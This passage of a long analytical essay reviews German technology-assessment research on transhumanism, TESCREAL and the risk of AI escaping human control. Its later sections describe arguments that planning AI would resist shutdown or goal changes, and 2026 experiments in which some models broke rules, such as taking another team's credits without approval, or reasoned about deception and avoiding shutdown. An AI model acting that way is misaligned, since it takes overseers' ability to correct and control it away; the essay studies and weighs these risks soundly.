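These people were closely connected. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the other three authors sat on its scientific advisory board with Musk and Bostrom. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had helped set up two of the four institutes and given money to the other two. Since 1999, the Edge Foundation, run by the literary agent John Brockman, had been bringing scientists together with the founders of Google, Amazon and Microsoft at what people called the "billionaires' dinners".

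Kehl and Coenen concluded from this that a fairly small group had turned speculation from the 1960s, chiefly Good's intelligence explosion, into a mass-media topic. They thought that the newer technical successes cited in support had little to do with strong AI. Unlike in the nanotechnology debate, leaders of the computer industry were now shaping the argument themselves as well as funding it. Kehl and Coenen warned parliament not to ignore the subject because the circle was small, and not to assume that it was urgent because members of the circle were famous or rich. They also rejected the popular claim that Google was the spearhead of transhumanism. An interview with its co-founder Larry Page showed, in their view, a rather old-fashioned faith in progress, which can exist without any wish to leave the body behind.

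The analysis is good evidence of who set the agenda, but a weaker reason to discount what they said. Kehl and Coenen wrote that the revival of strong AI had taken place less within AI research than around it, yet Russell co-wrote the textbook they cited in their own account of the field. Drawing on an earlier article by Coenen about "techno-visionary marketing", they also argued that promises of salvation and warnings of doom both win attention for technologies that do not exist. This may well be true, but if praise and alarm both count as promotion, nothing an industrialist says could count against the theory. It would be fairer to ask whether those who warn also accept burdens, such as rules that bind their own companies. Musk was an ambiguous case even then. In December 2015 he announced his support for OpenAI, a new research organisation that was to publish its results, and critics suspected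 that he simply wanted to compete with Google.

### What parliament was advised to do

Kehl and Coenen advised against a single broad debate on opportunities and risks, because the same device raises different questions in a hospital and in an army. They considered military use the most pressing case internationally and thought public discussion of autonomous weapons had begun far too late. They wanted Germany to avoid repeating that mistake in elder care, where robots might relieve staff but could also deprive patients of a say in their own lives. They proposed a follow-up project on care.

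They saw a problem about action behind both cases. Law and morality treat persons as agents and machines as tools, so only a person can be held responsible for damage. But once a robot learns from experience, its manufacturer may be unable to foresee what it does, and its owner may be unable to control it. A similar problem arises when an intelligent prosthesis completes a movement that its wearer has only begun. Legal experts thought the law could handle most of this. The authors were less confident about the moral questions, and they wanted a public debate instead of technical standard-setting by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which has no democratic mandate. They suggested as a guideline that people must never become means to a machine's ends, but admitted they did not know how to turn this into regulation.

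This part of the report is still relevant because none of its questions depends on conscious machines or an intelligence explosion. The authors feared that talk of cyborgs and superintelligence would draw attention away from these questions.

### The military temptation

The 2016 report had covered military research only marginally. Coenen (2021) made it central in *Transcending Natural Limitations*, an earlier German version of which, *Gegen Grenzen*, had appeared in the journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden* in 2017. He described a mutual temptation between transhumanists and the military. Transhumanism offers the armed forces and their suppliers far-reaching goals, above all a closer link between soldiers and computers, which promises to remove old limits on military power. It also lets them present their work in a flattering way, because if the aim is to free humanity from its natural limits,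 research on better soldiers can pass for a contribution to human emancipation, at least on the surface. In return, the military can pay for projects that transhumanists want and that civilian customers do not yet need.

The American initiative on converging technologies provides the clearest examples. DARPA took part in it and, as Kehl and Coenen noted, openly pursued human enhancement and non-therapeutic links between brains and machines during those years. The initiative's slogan of improving human performance came partly from military research. It forecast that soldiers in the 2040s would control vehicles and weapons by thought, perhaps before they had fully formed the command. Coenen also thinks that present-day transhumanism emerged where military research met the new computer industry and the counterculture of the 1970s.

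As with the companies in Coenen's earlier examples, shared goals do not prove influence. Generals have their own reasons for wanting faster reactions and better prostheses for the wounded, and the military agencies soon left the initiative. SUBNETS, a DARPA brain-implant programme that Kehl and Coenen mention, had therapeutic aims. Confirming the argument would require finding programme managers who took a goal from transhumanist writing, or projects that continued only because the military funded them.

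The claim about sponsorship also fits brain implants much better than superintelligence. Google, Apple and Amazon were already investing heavily in AI and robotics by 2016, and companies have since found enormous civilian demand for AI. Builders of advanced AI may welcome military contracts, but they do not need military funding to continue their work.

### Transhumanism as a substitute religion

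In July 2013 ITAS and Arizona State University held a symposium in Karlsruhe on transhumanism and religion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's late interest in the role of religion in "postsecular" societies had prompted the project behind the symposium. In *Transhumanism*, Mali, Coenen and Weinhardt (2013) summed up the leading idea as the question of whether transhumanism is a secularist attempt to re-enchant the world.

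Thorsten Moos made the most useful contribution on this point. He found three old religious stories about the end of time in transhumanist thinking: the coming perfection, the apocalypse, and the delay of Christ's return, which early Christians had expected within their lifetimes. All three appear in the debate about superintelligence. Kurzweil's followers expect an end to disease and scarcity, and finally a "cybernetic immortality". Others expect a hostile machine to end human history. And since the 1950s, AI researchers have repeatedly had to explain why the predicted breakthrough has not happened yet. Moos thought that transhumanists tell these stories without reflecting on them, and that theologians' long experience with disappointed expectations could help people deal with the subject more realistically.

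Coenen compared transhumanism to religion more firmly over time. In 2016 he and Kehl wrote only that some public statements by industry leaders made the label of a substitute religion seem not wholly invented. In *Transhumanism* (2017), Coenen called the worldview largely quasi-religious and said it presents technology as a means of salvation. In 2021 he wrote that it had become an "ersatz religion" for parts of the computer industry. The title of a 2022 chapter listed by ITAS plays on the German words for salvation (*Erlösung*) and solution (*Lösung*) and describes quasi-religious visions as both a challenge and an opportunity for technology assessment.

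This work describes more than one relationship between religion and visions of technology. Coenen told Gunkel and Stoff about Russian cosmism, a movement that wanted to use science to fulfil every promise of Christianity, including the resurrection of all the dead. The British tradition that he traces from Reade to Bernal attacked the churches and wanted to take their place. In Karlsruhe, Shai Lavi raised a third possibility by distinguishing religion as a picture of the universe from religion as a stock of ideas that secular people can also use. An engineer who talks of a coming transformation may be borrowing a religious image without holding any religious belief.

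Researchers would have to ask the engineers to find out which description fits, because statements by a few executives cannot settle it. John Evans presented data from twelve countries at the symposium and found a growing belief that science can give life meaning, but his finding is about whole populations, not engineers in particular. Elena Simakova doubted the premise and said that transhumanism was "nowhere near the real agendas of corporations". Sheila Jasanoff, who gave the public lecture, questioned whether scholars should take transhumanism seriously at that stage, given problems such as global poverty and oppression.

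### What the defenders answer

Transhumanists have long had a reply to the charge that their movement is a religion. Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) concedes that transhumanism may serve some of the purposes people once sought in religion, but points out that it relies on reason and evidence rather than supernatural power. The reply is fair about doctrine, because claims about ageing cells or machine learning can fail a test, unlike claims about the Last Judgement. It is less convincing about conduct, since people can hold on to a testable belief whatever the tests show, for example by moving the date whenever a forecast fails.

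At the symposium, Stefan Sorgner placed transhumanism in the naturalistic and rationalist tradition of the Enlightenment. Andy Miah argued that humanity had always been a work in progress, and that enhancement would let people choose what had so far been left to chance. Steve Fuller, more boldly, took pride in transhumanism's long Western ancestry because he saw the movement as a legitimate heir to the belief that reflective beings can understand and influence evolution.

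Critics also accused transhumanism of being ideological. Grunwald and Peter Wehling linked it to neoliberalism, and the historian of technology Gregg Zachary called Kurzweil a "circus act designed to stimulate an appetite for more production". Sorgner replied that transhumanists hold widely differing political views. Coenen is closer to the defenders on this point than one might expect. He observed that some left-wing "accelerationists", who hope for emancipation through faster technical progress, sound much like transhumanists. He asked whether transhumanism had become liberal capitalism's last ideological resort, in competition with nationalism and open religion. He thought that nobody could judge transhumanism without first asking what kind of society it was meant to serve.

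### The 2025 lectures and the TESCREAL dispute

Coenen lectured on these themes repeatedly in 2025, often in China. In April he spoke at the Shanghai Forum on "Two imaginative paths to non-human superintelligence, and their convergence and current relevance". In May he spoke at Hong Kong Baptist University on "TESCREAL, Religion and the Question of Gnosticism". Gnosticism refers to ancient religious currents that saw the material world as a prison from which knowledge frees the soul. In late November he gave two more lectures. One, in a Karlsruhe series on Big Tech, was about the recent production of ideology by oligarchs sympathetic to transhumanism. The other, for the Singularity Research Institute of East China Normal University, was about the socialist roots of transhumanism and their relevance for the concept of the singularity. ITAS lists the lectures only by title, date and place,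 so it is unclear from the list which two paths Coenen meant or whether he thinks that TESCREAL is Gnostic.

The acronym comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who set out their case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (an early libertarian form of it), singularitarianism, modern cosmism, the Rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres attribute companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, to this bundle of movements, which share members, donors and a vision of a technological utopia. They trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the present AI industry, where talk of safety and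 benefiting humanity helps companies escape accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

James Hughes, who had helped lead the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when the acronym was already circulating. They called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and defended a left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat separate movements as one and mistake philosophers' thought experiments for political programmes.

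Both sides are partly right. The overlap of people and money is real, as Tallinn's connections to all four institutes show. But groups with the same donor don't necessarily hold the same beliefs. Someone who gives to malaria charities for effective-altruist reasons may have no opinion about uploading minds, and people who want to halt the most advanced AI draw the opposite practical conclusion from people who want to build it quickly. The recommendation about defined tasks also doesn't depend on the history, because if nobody can test a general system adequately, that is a reason for caution no matter who first wanted to build one.

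### From ancestry to verdict

Gebru and Torres emphasise eugenicists among the ancestors of today's AI companies, Coenen emphasises socialists, and Fuller emphasises the Enlightenment. All of them can cite real people and texts, which suggests that the respectability of an idea's ancestors is a poor guide to whether the idea is true.

The Big Bang theory is a useful comparison. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began from a single dense point, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. It did resemble Genesis, and that may even explain why some people found it attractive. But astronomers settled the question by measuring radiation left over from the early universe.

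Good's argument about the intelligence explosion needs the same treatment. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than humans at all such tasks would also be better at designing machines, and each generation could build a superior one. A critic can object that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or that progress might depend on slow experiments and scarce chips. Neither objection depends on what Good read or who later gave money to Bostrom. Kehl and Coenen were right about the history when they described today's visionaries as imitators of Bernal and Good, but parliament could not judge the argument's soundness from its age, since the technology that makes an argument relevant may arrive 50 years later.

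The origins of a claim matter when people have to rely on someone's word. Few members of parliament can check a forecast about AI, so they reasonably want to know whether the forecaster has a financial stake in the outcome or belongs to a circle whose members mostly endorse one another's views. Either fact is a reason to give the forecaster's word less weight, but it doesn't affect any argument that an independent expert can examine.

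History can also show where to look for mistakes. Thinkers from a tradition that despised the body may underrate how much intelligent action depends on physical work in the world. Those from a tradition that trusted scientific elites may ask whether a superintelligence will obey its makers but forget to ask who gave the makers their authority. And people who expect salvation or doom from a single event may overlook slower changes, such as the transfer of decisions to systems that nobody can hold responsible.

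## Reviewing the case that AI could escape human control, 2024 to 2026

In 2019 Heil dismissed the question of a takeover by AI as academic. In 2024 he began a project on whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, which the Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded for 2024 and 2025. ITAS's project page, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, lists Heil as the leader of a team that included Jutta Jahnel, Clemens Ackerl and Jascha Bareis.

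The team planned to review the literature and then run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions and can revise their responses after seeing the others' answers. Expert interviews would then relate the results to Germany. As of July 2026, only the literature review had led to a published study. ITAS also listed an interview with one author, a paper on the hype around ChatGPT and several talks, but no results from the survey or the expert interviews.

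The team also wanted an outside report on the technical side, and offered up to 70,000 euros for it in ITAS's tender *Existential risk of AI*. The report had to cover which abilities could make AI an existential risk, how far current systems have them, how researchers can test for them, and what else would have to happen before people lost control. Bidders also had to assess instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. ITAS wanted to know whether this was an assumption or a necessary conclusion, what evidence supported it, and which countermeasures were feasible.

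The report was due on 30 September 2025, although miller-max's *Open call* (2025), a forum post from that April, gave 20 October as the end of the work. ITAS expected the authors to publish it soon after acceptance, but the project's list does not include it. Its absence matters because the literature review leaves most of these technical questions open.

### Karl von Wendt's case for concern

Heil had already discussed the opposing view with Karl von Wendt, a novelist who earned a doctorate on AI in 1988 and founded several companies in the field. In their interview, *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), von Wendt defined an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can block or evade every attempt to correct or stop those decisions.

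Von Wendt's argument begins with an example from economics, hiring a builder. The client must explain what they want, deal with the builder's interest in doing as little as possible for the money, and check work whose defects may appear only years later. Von Wendt thought all three problems get worse with AI, because people understand AI less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court.

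Von Wendt then turned to instrumental convergence. A system that can plan and whose model of the world includes itself cannot reach its goal if somebody switches it off or changes the goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, whatever the goal is. He did not consider GPT-4 or Gemini to be agents of this kind, but he feared that the critical phase could begin within the decade. He wanted developers to give up general systems until they knew how to control them, and to build specialised ones instead, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

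Heil called a loss of control very speculative and asked whether Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that escapes control to make paperclips had any basis in current technology. He rejected the claim that Germany ignored the risks of AI, but agreed that loss of control received less attention there. He also asked whether an AI would have to be general to escape control. Von Wendt replied that an AI that could not fry an egg might still escape if it could plan and was superhumanly good at manipulating people or technical systems.

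### The review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for the unstated assumptions behind academic warnings about AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They chose these databases because they expected the journals there to demand good arguments. They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after screening the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper and coded it on a shared sheet.

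They had three research questions:

- How do the papers define AI and risk, and how do they connect the two?
- How do they treat the timing, probability and plausibility of an AI out of control?
- Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers presented AI as a competitor to humans and measured its progress with games and benchmarks. A "considerable proportion" linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often on the assumption that better algorithms would eventually produce them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained poorly defined. A few papers avoided the problem of definition by starting with what needs protection, such as the right to life, an approach that also covers harm from simple systems.

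Bareis and colleagues found a widespread habit of assigning probabilities to future events. One author, Alexey Turchin, estimated a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years and assumed that human-level AI would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. According to the review, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini estimated that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. "Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe", their paper, argues for optimism, so the habit is not confined to alarmists. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make speculation look precise and put pressure on people to act.

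They found that "almost no" paper discussed the chips, energy, money or politics that AI depends on. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical and economic limits would slow progress. Another author, Leggett, compared runaway AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for profit.

The review turns these findings into a checklist for judging claims about existential risk. Von Wendt's interview was not among the 81 papers, but it is a good test case for it.

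| Subject | Questions in the checklist | Von Wendt's case |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Do games and benchmarks serve as proof of progress? Do the authors equate human and machine abilities? Which metaphors do they use? | He rejects humans as the yardstick, but points to AI's superiority at chess and Go |
| Loss of control | Do criteria such as consciousness define AI? Does the subject shift from AI to AGI, and by what criteria? What would prove that AGI exists and control is lost? Do superhuman abilities simply follow from more computing power? | He needs no consciousness and defines lost control, but says nobody knows where the threshold lies |
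| Forecasts | Is the expected growth linear, exponential or contingent? Do the authors treat the risk as calculable? Do tone and imagery suggest a sudden break? | He gives no probability, relies on experts' shrinking timelines and speaks of a race across a minefield |
| Conditions | Does the argument include economic, material and political factors? Does it cover ownership, infrastructure and regulation? Does it rest on theory alone? | He discusses commercial rivalry and regulation, but no limits on chips or energy |
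| Speaker | Do the authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in attention to AI? | He sells novels on the subject |

The checklist reveals weaknesses in his forecast. It weakens his main argument less, because that argument does not depend on a specific date or on machines being conscious.

### From gaps in the papers to a verdict

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful-worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. They take the term from David Brock, who used it for problems that would be nice to have compared with today's agonies.

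Their sample is too narrow for this verdict. Much technical work on AI appears in preprints and company reports, which the two databases largely miss. The search terms narrow the sample further, since an engineer who tests whether a model resists shutdown may never mention extinction. The authors concede that the databases do not cover all publications or views, but they mainly mean that critics are missing. They also ran their search before most of the experiments on AI agents.

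The findings are hard to check because the authors rarely say how many of the 81 papers they mean by "many" or "a considerable proportion". They had coded every paper, so they could have counted. They did publish the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so someone else could do the count.

A larger problem is that a gap in a set of papers is not evidence about AI systems. Chips may be scarce or plentiful even if hardly any author discusses their supply. The review gives policymakers a reason not to rely on these papers, but it doesn't show that the danger is implausible. Its criticism of claims about consciousness also doesn't apply to every version of the argument. One paper in the sample, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, describes the dangerous systems as better than humans at things like planning, persuasion and hacking, none of which obviously requires consciousness. TAB's 2016 report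 had also mixed up consciousness and capability.

The paper also gets Marc Andreessen's position wrong. It says that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen is a prominent opponent of that agenda. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error and argued for building AI as fast as possible. A checklist that asks about speakers' interests is useful only if its users know the speakers' positions.

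### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is limited, so focusing on a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less of it for present problems such as the power of large technology companies. This is close to Nordmann's older objection to speculative ethics. One of their examples is SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any yet known. But the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that talk of catastrophe mainly helps companies avoid regulation.

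In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reconstruct this charge as a two-step argument that people can test. The first step is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

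They find little support for the causal claims. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives signed the best-known public warning, from the Center for AI Safety, but so did academics, politicians and others who do not share their commercial interests. Even if the warnings attracted money, some of it could go towards solving present problems.

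Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument, which anyone can do. Swoboda and colleagues are right that critics have to show that warnings about losing control of AI distract from its present harms. But a lack of evidence does not rule this out, since a parliamentary committee that spends time on one topic has less time for others. Researchers could compare how much committee time and funding went to discrimination or surveillance by AI before and after the warnings of 2023. Independent testing and legal liability would avoid the conflict because they apply to both kinds of harm.

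### How strong is instrumental convergence?

The review cites Thorstad for his doubts about rapid growth in AI. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), responds more directly to von Wendt's kind of argument. It separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for existential risk requires, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

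In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt to prove something like the thesis. They imagined an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and asked what happens when the rewards are reshuffled. They proved that at least as many reshufflings favour a state that keeps more options open as favour one that keeps fewer. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most reshufflings favour staying switched on.

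Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is still a long way from disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By Turner's method of counting, most agents would now choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to solve. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would recognise the trick, but then counting options no longer predicts what agents do. Finally, an agent acts on the rewards it has, so if it values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2, it will shut down, however many reshufflings of those rewards would have kept it running.

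These objections are effective against the proof, but they don't settle which values training will produce. Thorstad expects capable language models to understand human wishes too well to make crude mistakes, and quotes GPT-4o refusing to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's chat replies are weak evidence of how it will act, so the thesis also needs to be tested on systems that can act.

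### What researchers measured in 2026

Dung, one of the philosophers the ITAS team criticised, has since helped to test the thesis on working systems. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten AI models seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the model could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran each model on each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

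The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the approved procedure made the largest difference, raising the number from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less often if it did not help with the task, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful.

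These results support a modest version of von Wendt's argument, since some systems break rules that stand between them and an assigned goal, but they don't support the catastrophic version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and some of the shortcuts were not classic cases of instrumental convergence. The tasks were short and simulated, and companies have since released stronger models.

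Another experiment suggests that more training for success need not make such behaviour more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, during training that rewards answers a program can check, for example in mathematics. At 16 stages they gave it the same 76 scenarios, and a second AI model judged whether its replies contained reasoning about topics such as deception or avoiding shutdown. The share of such replies rose from 25.0 per cent before this training to 46.1 per cent early in it, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

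A larger model from the same family also ended lower than it started, at 22.4 per cent, down from 35.5. But the experiment covers only one family of models and measures what they write, not what they do. Two AI judges agreed on only 69 per cent of the smaller model's replies on average. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that a model may have become less likely to express this reasoning but kept the underlying tendency. Still, their result counts against the idea that stronger optimisation always brings more of this behaviour.

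### Computing power and expert opinion

The ITAS review relies on Thorstad's earlier work for the claim that AI will run into material limits. Thorstad pointed to falling research productivity and to the end of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. But companies can add computing power by buying more chips, so the end of Moore's law would not by itself stop computing power from growing. Thorstad was also arguing specifically against the singularity, and humans might lose control of AI without one. For example, the skilled manipulator that von Wendt described would not have to improve itself.

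The ITAS survey remains unpublished, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) have completed a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, highest, at 21.5 per cent. They thought practical countermeasures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent.

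In these figures, a catastrophe means a loss of more than 100 billion dollars or more than a million deaths, so readers can infer little from them about the risk of extinction. Forecasting tournaments that used much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies, which partly answers the ITAS team's objection to false precision.

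The ITAS team had complained that the literature on existential risk neglects corporate power. The Delphi experts, at least, were concerned about who owns advanced AI as well as about the technology itself. They rated the concentration of power at 18.0 per cent and, when asked for their three greatest concerns, named it more often than any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.
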